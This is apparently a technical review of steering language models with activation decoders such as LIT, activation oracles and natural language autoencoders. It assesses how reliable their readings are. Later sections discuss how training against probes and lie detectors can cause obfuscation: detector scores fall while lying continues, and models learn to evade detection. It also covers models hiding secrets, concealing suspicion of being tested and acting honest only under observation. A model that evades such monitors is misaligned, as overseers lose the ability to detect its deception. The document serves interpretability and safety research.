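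| Reinforcement Control | No target, only a reward for each reading | No | Yes, in the edited layer | Only with a saved copy of the layer |
| NLA edit | The difference between two reconstructed explanations | No | No | Yes, by no longer adding the vector |

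## How far can the decoder's answers be believed?

Steering with this loss assumes that the decoder's answer correctly describes the target model. If the decoder already misdescribes unsteered models, its gradient will point towards the wrong change from the first step.

A decoder can reach a correct answer in several ways. It may read something in the activations that the target's text doesn't reveal, such as a goal the target acquired in training. It may reconstruct the text the target has just read, since the activations preserve much of it, and answer from that. Or it may give whatever answer the question makes likely, since it is itself a language model. A high score on a reading test is evidence of the first only if the test rules out the other two.

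### Answering without the activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it can be obtained from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They reused the six factual tasks on which Pan and colleagues' LIT decoder had beaten probes and untrained patching. They trained their own LIT decoder for Llama-3.1-8B, then asked an ordinary copy of Llama the same questions, giving it the target's text but no activations.

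They also trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from layer 15 activations. An ordinary Llama then used the reconstructed text to answer the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Fact | LIT decoder | Llama with the original text | Llama with the reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Country a food comes from | 45 | 58 | 59 |
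| Position an athlete plays | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Company behind a product | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Constellation of a star | 41 | 43 | 42 |

All three columns average 64%. With Mistral's Ministral-8B, the text-only model averaged 68% and the LIT decoder 61%. The decoder's success on these tasks is therefore no evidence that it reads anything specific to the target. The tie is unsurprising because the decoder and the target start as the same model, with the same stored facts about currencies. A fair test needs facts that are stored only in the target.

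Li and colleagues created such facts by training target models on biographies of invented people. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by the person's name, the LIT decoder gave the person's country correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its score fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned. With invented names and invented attributes, it scored 0% on all six questions. In a similar experiment, Karvonen and colleagues' broadly trained oracles did slightly better.

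They then trained a decoder on the invented biographies and used it to read the activations of a target model that had not been trained on them. It averaged 27% accuracy across the six attributes, compared with 24% when the target had learned the biographies too. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing accounts for part of both figures. Still, a decoder that translated the target's activations should do better when the target has learned the answer. A linear probe scored only 25% on the target that had learned the biographies, so that target's activations may have held little readable information about these people.

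The hidden-persona test, in which the LIT decoder beat GPT-4, is harder to dismiss because the user's messages didn't mention the persona. But the persona came from an instruction in the target model's prompt, so anyone with the full prompt could read it there. The test therefore doesn't show that the decoder can read a goal that came from training and appears in no prompt. It may still be enough evidence for steering towards a persona, because the aim there is to reproduce the effects of an instruction.

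### Text inversion

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda call it text inversion when an oracle paraphrases nearby text that it has recovered from the activations. Oracles are trained heavily to recover such text, since the task in 600,000 of their million training examples is to produce neighbouring words. If the target model writes about modular arithmetic and then hesitates, an oracle that answers "it is uncertain about modular arithmetic" may have recovered only the topic.

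To control for this, the researchers kept the text the same and varied the target's state. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the work, describes 25 pairs of problems. One version of each problem was complete, and the other lacked a necessary figure, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases from the target's reasoning that fitted both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle read each phrase's activations in both versions and gave the same verdict for 53 of the 54. It reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems and never identified what was missing from the incomplete ones.

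In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it. It offered 10 and 12 for every problem, even when the answer was −8,369. The correct number may have ranked high among its other candidates, but the researchers didn't check. In a third test, the target changed its answer to suit the user's stated preference but didn't mention the user in its reasoning. The oracle separated these cases from honest ones with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe scored 0.77, but it was tested on the same examples it was trained on.

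The oracles did better when the researchers added a "pirate" vector to the target's activations. At low strength, the target's text hardly changed and a model that read only the text detected nothing, but the oracle detected the shift. This is the closest of these tests to steering, and text inversion can't explain the result. It is also an easy case, because the oracles trained on the dataset from Pan and colleagues, which includes pirates.

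Steering could sometimes work even if the decoder were doing text inversion. If a decoder answered "Promote veganism" whenever the nearby text seemed to mention veganism, its gradient would push the target's activations towards those of a request that mentions veganism. The target might well then respond with vegan recipes. A decoder that worked this way would be a poor guide to honesty, because dishonest people also write about honesty.

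### False claims in NLA explanations

An oracle can guess the answer from the wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question raised or lowered the scores of their trained oracles by about 10%. An NLA receives no question, so if its explanation describes a user as Russian, nothing in its prompt suggested that description. The researchers consider such unprompted statements stronger evidence than an oracle's answers.

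NLA explanations nonetheless contain many false claims, or confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text the target had read and found that the rate of false ones stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about themes were more reliable than specific ones. Zhang and Turner, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, report that for Claude Opus 4.6 the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% about a named person or thing, and 24% about details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for recurring themes.

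NLAs for open models give worse results. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of their claims. In one example, the text says that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly says that the text is about someone's real name, but gives the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs themselves on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found may therefore be specific to the Claude models.

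Zhang and Turner tested how well the reconstruction score indicates whether an NLA's claims are true. NLA training begins with Claude's guesses about what the target model is thinking. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B from guesses that Claude was asked to make false, and another from normal guesses. After training, the first explained 0.68 of the variance in the activations, and the second 0.70. Only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text, compared with 7.6% of the second's. The normal NLA had started at 21%, so reinforcement learning made its claims less accurate while its reconstructions improved.

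Zhang and Turner suggest two possible reasons. Even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An NLA that they trained on only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last word, scored 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decipher. Both NLAs used a small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. But if a mostly false explanation can score almost as well as a more truthful one, a high score doesn't show that an explanation's claims are true.

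Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined individual claims. If r(z) is the reconstruction score of explanation z, and z′ is the same explanation with one claim changed to a false alternative, the claim's contribution is

Δ = r(z) − r(z′)

In Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Δ exceeded the threshold for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. Dingeto regards this as a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that matter. Probes were also about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic, so many of the details were probably never in the activation. When a detail is missing, the verbaliser can't get it from the activation, and the training doesn't penalise it for making one up.

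The training can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. An explanation that narrows this to left or right is informative. But the average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor's best prediction is no closer than before, and the verbaliser gets no reward for the information.

Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the text correctly describes what the activation does. Denamganaï (October 2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured a similar gap on one released NLA. The reconstructor scored an activation's own explanation above explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored the original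 explanation above a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, on a sample of 35. The standard error is 6.7 points, so this is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. A person would probably do no better, because the test compared the reconstructor's guess with the true activation, which a person never sees. The false claims were all about the conversation, so the test didn't cover claims about the model's own goals or plans.

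A LIT decoder learns from questions with known answers, so its training directly rewards correct answers, unlike an NLA's. But steering also requires the decoder to distinguish between different statements about the same topic. If it gives "Promote veganism" and "Warn people about veganism" similar probabilities for the same activations, raising the probability of the first may only make the target model more likely to discuss veganism, not to promote it. A developer could check for this before steering by comparing the two probabilities on models instructed to do one or the other.

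### Do the readings tell us anything new?

Explanations full of false details can still carry useful information. Lek and colleagues gave a language model only an NLA's explanation and asked it to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. With the released NLAs, it chose correctly 97% to 99% of the time. It could also predict fairly well whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

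*Would this change your answer?* (2026) sets a harder test, in which an AI agent must predict how editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. Access to activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders didn't improve the agent's predictions. This is compatible with Lek and colleagues' result, because the explanation was the only source of information in their test, while here the agent could already see the prompt and the readings apparently added nothing useful.

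Editing explanations gives stronger evidence in one respect, because the decoder's guesses alone can't change the target's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rhyme edits, which worked about half the time, show that a description can identify a direction that affects behaviour, but not that the rest of the explanation is true.

The most persuasive case involves an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one transcript, it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian even before that word, and the target still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five transcripts they studied, the explanations named the eventual language well before the target used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the training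 data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they found such data when they searched for it.

Here the readings led to a correct prediction about something outside the model. But this is a selected success, with no count of the hypotheses that led nowhere. The useful part of the readings was also a recurring theme, and NLAs are most reliable on recurring themes.

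Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected one. The rate mostly fell when the researchers made prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they added a vector meant to increase or decrease awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state varies with these changes, but point out that it could represent how artificial the prompt looks rather than a belief about being tested.

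The results are less encouraging for reasoning that never appears in the text. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought*, Hu and Greenblatt tested whether open-weight NLAs could describe how a model solves a maths problem when it writes no working. Their answer was "possibly, but definitely not reliably". They think the reconstructions are too coarse to capture differences as small as the details of such reasoning.

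### Reading a fine-tuned copy

The first steering update makes the target differ from the model the decoder was trained to read, so steering works only if the decoder can still interpret the altered copy.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide good evidence that an NLA's explanations can reflect information in the activations that isn't in the text. They fine-tuned copies of four open models to conceal one word each ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), then applied the original models' NLAs to the copies without further training. On identical text that contained none of the three words, the explanations included the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's at no more than 2.8%. Neither text inversion nor the verbaliser's general knowledge can explain this difference, because only the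 activations differed between copies.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that an activation oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word of a copy of that model 93% of the time while the copy was giving hints about the word. The oracle did worse on copies trained to refuse all questions about the word.

Retraining the decoder on the altered model can make its answers less reliable. For one group of copies, the original decoder recovered the secret word 94% of the time, while decoders trained on a copy with the same secret recovered it only 35% of the time. A probe could still find the word inside the retrained decoder, so the information had reached the decoder but was missing from its answer. A decoder trained on a copy with a different secret scored 71%, which suggests that retrained decoders learn to leave out the one word that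 was present throughout their own training.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the original NLAs reconstruct the activations of fine-tuned copies. The table shows results for 20 secret-word copies of each model. A shift of 0 means fine-tuning left the activations unchanged, and a shift of 1 means it moved them about as far as they typically vary between ordinary prompts. The last two columns give the change in the fraction of variance explained.

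| Model | Median shift, prompts about the secret | Change, prompts about the secret | Change, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Light fine-tuning did little harm to the original NLA's reconstructions, except in Llama, the largest model. Llama's NLA had started from such a high score, however, that it still reconstructed the fine-tuned copies' activations about as well as Qwen's NLA reconstructed the original Qwen's. After much heavier training, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

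Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted the original model's activations from the copy's and had the NLA describe the difference. On three models fine-tuned on harmful advice, an AI judge scored from 1 to 5 how well each method identified what the training was about. NLAs averaged 2.67 and an activation oracle 3.18. An agent that could only question the two models, with at most five prompts, scored 1.80. An earlier method that combines simple readings of the difference with steering, and needs no trained decoder, scored highest at 3.55.

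These tests probably make transfer look easier than it often is. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can detect. A secret word is a very narrow subject, and training on a broad goal such as honesty may leave a fainter or more scattered trace.

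Steering with LIT trains only a small LoRA, like light fine-tuning, but it tries to change the response to every request it trains on. The prompts about the secret, which moved the activations three to five times as far as neutral ones, are therefore the better comparison. The NLA for Llama-3.3-70B lost the most on those prompts.

Longer training could make a frozen decoder unreliable even if the activations still contain the information it needs. Dingeto found that probes performed almost at chance after the model they read was trained for 1,500 more steps. A simple linear translation between the old and new activations, fitted without labels, restored them. A developer could realign a decoder this way during ordinary fine-tuning. During steering, though, a translation fitted to turn the steered model's activations back into the original's would also remove much of the change that steering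 had made, so the decoder would describe a model closer to the unsteered one.

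## Does the desired answer show that the goal has changed?

Pan and colleagues base their strongest claim about goals on an experiment with harmful personas. They steered Llama to be a rogue biologist, hacker or chemist, then gave it 30 harmful requests and 30 harmless, open-ended ones, such as a request for an esoteric piece of code. The unsteered model produced nothing harmful. The steered model gave harmful replies to all of the harmful requests and 87% of the harmless ones. They take this to suggest that the method can modify the model's internal "goals" or "drives".

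That claim rests on what the model wrote. A developer who steers towards honesty may have no such striking replies to point to, and may be tempted to rely on the decoder instead. The argument would then be:

1. If the decoder answers that a model has a certain goal, the model has that goal.
2. After steering, the decoder answers that the target model has the chosen goal.
3. Therefore, the target model has the chosen goal.

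Successful training makes the second premise true, so the conclusion depends on the first. Decoders make many mistakes even about unsteered models, but steering would be a problem even for a much more accurate decoder. A decoder learns from models that were told to have a goal, so it learns which answer goes with the goal. The argument also requires that nothing except the goal produces that answer. This could be roughly true of activations from ordinary text but false of activations that training has selected because they produce the answer.

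Suppose that half of all models are honest, and that the decoder answers "honest" for 90% of the honest models and 10% of the dishonest ones. The answer "honest" then raises the probability that a model is honest from 50% to 90%. But if a developer trains every model until the decoder answers "honest", the answer no longer distinguishes honest models from dishonest ones. The training may have made most of the models honest or none of them, and the developer would need some other measurement to find out.

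The decoder's answer may also depend on how the question is worded. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an activation oracle tried to identify the recommendation a model was about to make. From the same activations, it succeeded in 2 of 16 cases when the question was open and in 11 of 16 when the question named the two options. Guessing between two options would succeed in about 8. One simple check after steering is to ask the decoder about the goal in wording that was not used in training. If it no longer gives the chosen answer, the training has probably fitted the wording of the question.

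### One activation, two readouts

The earlier two-number example of a training step can also show how a reading can differ from behaviour. The decoder's log-odds for the chosen answer were h₁ + 2h₂, and the first step moved h from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1.0). Suppose the target's later layers compute its behaviour from the same h, and the log-odds that it behaves as the answer describes are h₁ alone.

| Steps taken | h | Probability of the chosen answer | Probability of the behaviour |
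|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | (0.50, 1.00) | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 2 | (0.58, 1.15) | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 3 | (0.63, 1.26) | 0.96 | 0.65 |

The first step raises the decoder's log-odds by 2.5. Four fifths of that gain comes from h₂, which has no effect on the behaviour. More training hardly helps, because the steps shrink as the decoder's confidence rises. The decoder reaches 92% after one step, but the behaviour would need more than 50,000 steps at the same learning rate to reach that level.

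For a small step, the result depends on the angle between two directions. If the decoder's log-odds rise fastest along d and the behaviour's along b, then

gain in the behaviour's log-odds / gain in the decoder's log-odds = (b · d) / (d · d)

Here d is (1, 2) and b is (1, 0), so the ratio is 1/5. If b were (2, −1), at right angles to d, the first step would leave the behaviour at 50%. If b were (1, −1), the step would reduce the behaviour to 38%, so the model would behave less like the description even though the decoder's confidence in the description increased.

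Every activation h for which h₁ + 2h₂ = 2.5 gives the decoder's chosen answer a probability of 92%, but the probability of the behaviour differs among these activations. It is 92% at (2.5, 0) and 50% at (0, 1.25). Training reached (0.5, 1.0), which is the nearest of these activations to the start. Following the gradient tends to find a nearby solution, and which solution is nearby depends on the numbers the decoder is most sensitive to, regardless of how the target uses them.

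LIT's training on many requests rules out some meaningless solutions, but a shift that affects only the decoder could also work for every request.

### Gradients through probes

Researchers tested the same idea on probes before LatentQA existed. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used BERT, an older language model, and probes that decode a sentence's grammatical structure from its activations. Some of their sentences were ambiguous, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [blank] falling." The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They froze a probe and used its gradient to change the activations until the probe decoded the structure they wanted.

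BERT's choice of word changed to match the new structure with one kind of probe, but did not change consistently with another. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, no probe produced a consistent effect, even though the probes' readings changed as intended. The researchers suggested that this version might not use grammatical structure.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found a different explanation in a follow-up, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* They estimated how much information about structure each half of an activation holds. In the question-answering model, the halves held 2.7 and 2.8 nats (a unit of information), and the whole activation held 2.8. The model evidently stores much of this information twice. If a probe reads one copy while the model's later layers use the other, the probe's gradient changes the copy that doesn't affect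 the model's answer, as in the two-number example.

They then trained new probes with dropout, which blanks out a random part of each activation during training so that a probe can't rely on a single copy of the information. Editing activations with gradients from these probes did change the question-answering model's answers in the way grammar required. In two other models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no probe shifted the prediction by more than one percentage point, so those models may not use grammatical structure at all.

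Dropout made the probes less accurate, but their gradients had larger effects. The decoder with the lowest reading loss, which Pan and colleagues picked, may therefore not be the best one for steering. In the two-number example, a decoder trained with dropout might weight both numbers equally, with log-odds of 1.5h₁ + 1.5h₂. One step would then bring the behaviour to 68% instead of 62%, although the decoder itself would reach only 90%.

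A changed output is also weak evidence unless the new output is the one the edit should produce. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) used gradients through non-linear probes to alter a variable that a model might compute while producing its answer. The edits changed both the probe's reading and the model's answer, but the new answer was almost never the one that the variable's new value implied. The answer changed even when the model shouldn't have needed the variable. The paper compares the altered activations to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a classifier. A LatentQA decoder is also non-linear and much larger than these probes, and it may be at least as easy to fool.

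Simpler interventions that add a vector have also failed to control behaviour, even when the signal could be read accurately. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examined a direction that represents how authoritative a source in the prompt appears. A direction learned from facts about states identified authority in questions about countries, and vice versa, with scores of at least 0.995 out of 1. Yet adding a direction learned from one topic had almost no effect on whether the model followed the source in the other. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a readable signal in a Gemma model failed to control the risks the model chose to take. A decoder could therefore pass reading tests on new subjects and still provide a gradient that barely changes behaviour.

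### Steering vectors found through an oracle

The most direct test so far is *Dreaming Vectors*, an informal 2026 project that used a frozen activation oracle for Gemma 2 9B. The project started with a random vector and adjusted it using the oracle's gradient until the oracle gave a chosen one-word answer with about 99% probability. It then added the vector to the ordinary Gemma model's activations halfway through its layers, without changing any weights.

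Some vectors worked well. When asked for five animals, Gemma usually began with an elephant and a giraffe. With a vector optimised for the answer "bird", it listed a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren. Vectors for "owl" and "business" had no clear effect. A vector for sycophancy worked about 30% of the time, and the author estimates that most of the examples showed some effect in about 40% of attempts. In other attempts the model became incoherent or changed in an unintended way.

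One vector was optimised for the answer "man" to a question about the user's gender. Adding it should have made Gemma suggest men's clothes for a wedding, but Gemma suggested a mixture of dresses and suits. It suggested a shirt, jacket, trousers, shoes and tie only when the author subtracted the vector. Another vector for "man" did produce men's clothes, but Gemma listed them in Dutch, which the objective did not rule out. The author also found a vector that produced the desired answer from the oracle without changing the model's behaviour.

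The successful vectors had a cosine similarity mostly below 0.05 with those found by contrasting prompts. That is barely more than chance would give, since two random vectors with 3,584 entries, the size of Gemma's activations, typically have a similarity of about 0.017 in magnitude. The contrast vectors also led the oracle to give the desired answer, so at least two nearly unrelated directions can produce the same answer, and both can influence behaviour.

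Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Later layers largely ignore some directions, so adding one of these to a working vector produces a different vector with almost the same effect. In their experiments, vectors from two extraction methods had similarities between −0.54 and 0.32 but produced similar text. But the pair at −0.54 is hard to accept as evidence, because if two vectors that point in partly opposite directions have the same effect, the simplest explanation is that neither had much effect.

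*Dreaming Vectors* was a small project that took about 20 hours and used one model. Its author judged the replies by eye and published the most interesting ones, so the 40% is an impression rather than a count. LIT might work better because it trains on 15 full-sentence answers and many requests instead of optimising one vector for one word. Even so, the project shows that a confident reading can come with the intended behaviour, a different behaviour or no visible change.

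### Four outcomes for a model that reads as honest

Suppose a developer asks the decoder how the assistant treats users, and trains the model until the decoder answers "It is honest with them, even when a lie would serve it better". At least four things could have happened. In the table, a false statement is one that contradicts the answer the model gives when it has no reason to lie, so honest mistakes don't count.

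| What changed | Tone of replies | False statements on requests like those in training | False statements in new situations where lying would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Any | Fewer | Fewer |
| A persona or style | More candid | As before | As before |
| Only the reading | As before | As before | As before |
| Behaviour on the training prompts alone | Any | Fewer | As before |

The developer can tell a changed goal from a changed style by counting false statements where tone can't show, such as in yes-or-no answers or completed forms. The same count distinguishes a changed goal from a change only in what the activations decode to. If the model has learned to be honest only on prompts like those in training, testing it in new situations can reveal this, such as in a negotiation or a long task where it could hide its own error.

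Raters who compare the tone of replies without knowing which model wrote them should notice a new style but not a new reading. The developer can also count false statements on requests like those in training. The count should fall if the model has become honest only on those prompts, but not if it has only a new style or a new reading. Few requests in a collection like Dolly give a model any reason to lie, though, so the developer would have to write similar requests that do.

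A model may tell fewer lies only because it refuses more questions, so the developer should count refusals separately. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering one behaviour shifts others in systematic and very uneven ways, so steering against lying could plausibly increase refusals too. If a model tells no lies in 60 tests, its true rate of lying could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tests with no lies.

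A harder test is to change the facts and check whether the model's answer changes with them. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used this idea in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* to test whether an edit had changed a model's internal state or only pushed it towards an answer. They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then edited the activation for one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly.

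The steering vectors tested on two language tasks produced the right answer without recreating the activation that normally goes with it. They changed the models' answers only at 77 and 26 times the size of the natural difference between activations with and without the task. Copying in the natural activation at the steered layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying it in at every later layer.

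For honesty, the equivalent would be a pair of cases with opposite honest answers. Suppose a buyer asks a model acting for a car dealer whether a car has been in an accident, and the service record lists an accident in one case but not in the other. An honest model would report an accident only when the record lists one, while a model that has merely learned to confess faults, because confession sounds honest, would report one in both cases.

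Even if a model represents being honest and sounding honest differently, steering may not be able to change one without the other. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) could distinguish agreement with a correct statement from compliance with the user in a model's activations, but a vector computed from both kinds of agreement affected both. The paper leaves open whether a finer intervention, for example on individual attention heads, could affect only one.

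None of these tests settles the matter if the model recognises them as tests and is honest only under observation.

Pan and colleagues' rogue personas clearly involved more than a change in what the activations decode to, because the model's replies changed too. The harmful requests were also unlike the general instructions used in training, so the change wasn't confined to the training prompts. The remaining explanations are a new goal or a new persona. The harmless requests are better evidence for these than the harmful ones, because a model that had only lost its refusals wouldn't be expected to bring up harmful material in response to a harmless request. The 87% is 26 of 30 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

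A persona explains the replies better than a changed goal does. An agent that wanted to cause harm would often have reason to hide it, whereas a model playing a villain displays villainy whenever it can. The 15 questions in the steering recipe also call for a persona. The replies are dangerous in either case, but the distinction matters for honesty, because a model that plays an honest assistant may stop being honest when an instruction or a long conversation suggests another role.

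### When a decoder's gradient should be meaningful

The best reason for optimism is that the decoder starts as a copy of the target. In the two-number example, the problem arose because the decoder and the target used h differently. If the target's upper layers respond to a certain feature when the target produces an honest reply, a copy may respond to the same feature when it answers a question about honesty. The decoder's gradient would then change a feature that the target uses.

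The layers don't line up as well as this suggests. Pan and colleagues take activations from layer 15 and insert them at layer 0 of the decoder, so the activations first pass through 15 layers that would normally come before them. Inserting them at layer 15 would send them directly into copies of the layers that follow in the target. Their search over layers included this option, which gave a reading loss of 1.076 instead of 1.013. If these are averages per token, each token of the correct answer becomes about 6% less probable on average, which is a small drawback if the gradient is more useful. They chose the layers for reading and didn't report a comparison for steering.

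The shared origin of the oracle and the target could also produce misleading successes. *Dreaming Vectors* considers whether a vector might simply make any copy of Gemma more likely to produce the chosen word, which would affect both the oracle and the target without representing a concept. The paper expresses doubt about this, because early and middle layers represent concepts differently, but doesn't test it. A decoder built from another model, such as the shared Qwen decoder described earlier, would allow such a test.

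Research on image classifiers gives a more precise condition for meaningful gradients. An ordinary classifier's gradient tends to look like noise to a person. If developers train the classifier to resist small changes to its input, its gradient highlights the object in the picture, and following the gradient can produce a rough image of a chosen class. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) attribute this to natural images occupying a small part of the space of all possible images. They treat that part as a surface, called a manifold, and distinguish changes that stay on it from changes that leave it.

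Their theorem concerns very small amounts of random noise. It states that a classifier is insensitive to changes that leave the surface exactly when its gradient lies along the surface. The quantity to keep small is

‖g − Pg‖² / ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient and Pg is the part of it that lies along the surface. If ordinary activations in the two-number example varied only in h₁, the decoder's gradient, which points along (1, 2), would have a ratio of 4/5. Most of each step would move h towards activations that no text produces.

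Their experiments on image models support the theory. Adding noise to the training inputs and penalising large gradients both made classifiers less sensitive to changes that leave the surface and made their gradients more meaningful, although the classifiers could also become too robust. Similarly, a developer could train a LatentQA decoder on noisy activations, perhaps with dropout. The noise would make the decoder's gradients less likely to lead to unnatural activations, and the dropout would spread the gradient over every copy of the information.

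Even natural activations would not show that the goal has changed. If the decoder relies on text inversion, its gradient could lead only to the natural activations of a model that is reading about honesty.

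## What happens to an interpretability tool when a model is trained on it?

After steering a model towards honesty, a developer would still like the decoder to detect dishonesty in the model. But the training could cause obfuscation, where a tool's output looks good while the unwanted behaviour continues.

Several groups have trained models on the output of probes. The models often improved and the probes often kept working, but there were also bad failures. Most of these experiments used reinforcement learning, which puts a different kind of pressure on the tool than frozen-decoder steering does, so their results may not carry over.

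### Direct and indirect pressure

Suppose that a model writes a text y with probability π(y), that h stands for its activations as it processes y, and that a reward R depends on both. The average reward is

J = Σ π(y) · R(y, h)

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The model's weights affect J in two ways, because they determine how probable each text is and which activations go with it. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights, the product rule gives

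∇J = Σ ∇π(y) · R + Σ π(y) · ∇R

Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇log π(y), both sums are averages over texts that the model writes:

∇J = E[R · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R]

The text term, E[R · ∇log π(y)], makes texts with high rewards more probable. The activation term, E[∇R], changes the activations for each text while holding the text fixed.

Policy-gradient methods, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, compute only the text term. They treat the reward as a plain number, whether it comes from a person or a probe, and no gradient passes through its source. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, proves this for probe penalties. This kind of training therefore puts indirect pressure on the probe.

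Frozen-decoder steering uses only the activation term. Its texts are fixed requests, so the model samples nothing during training. The reward is the log probability of the chosen answer, and its gradient runs through the decoder. This is direct pressure. (SelfIE's Reinforcement Control falls in between, since its reader supplies only a reward but its loss acts on the activation.)

Suppose, for example, that a model lies half the time. The reward is 1 for a lie and 0 for the truth, but the developer subtracts twice a lie detector's score. That score is 0.9 for a lie and 0 for the truth, so the net reward for a lie is 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8. The text term for the log-odds of lying is then 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.2, so training makes lies rarer.

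Suppose another weight sets the detector's log-odds on a lie and affects nothing else. The text term for this weight is zero, and the activation term is −2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09. Training on the activation term therefore lowers the detector's score while the model lies as often as before. Once the score falls below 0.5, a lie gets a higher reward than the truth, and the text term starts to make lies more common.

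In a real model, the same weights affect both the text and the activations, so indirect pressure can change activations as a side effect. Direct pressure is still riskier, because at every step a gradient through the tool gives the change in activations that improves the tool's output fastest. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce an evasive text after the model happens to write one.

### When a penalty produces an honest model

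Even indirect pressure can cause serious problems. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a setting in which a model is rewarded for lying unless a detector catches it. Each of the paper's 65,000 examples has background information, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an assistant's log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

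The detector was a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 5% of the examples. Simulated labellers then compared the two replies in each remaining example. They chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie 5% of the time according to the paper, though its formula gives 12%. The detector affected training only through these choices.

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels with DPO, which learns from the fixed pairs of replies, and with GRPO, a policy-gradient method in which the model writes new replies and a reward model scores them. The table shows three of the resulting models, each tested on 100 prompts.

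| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

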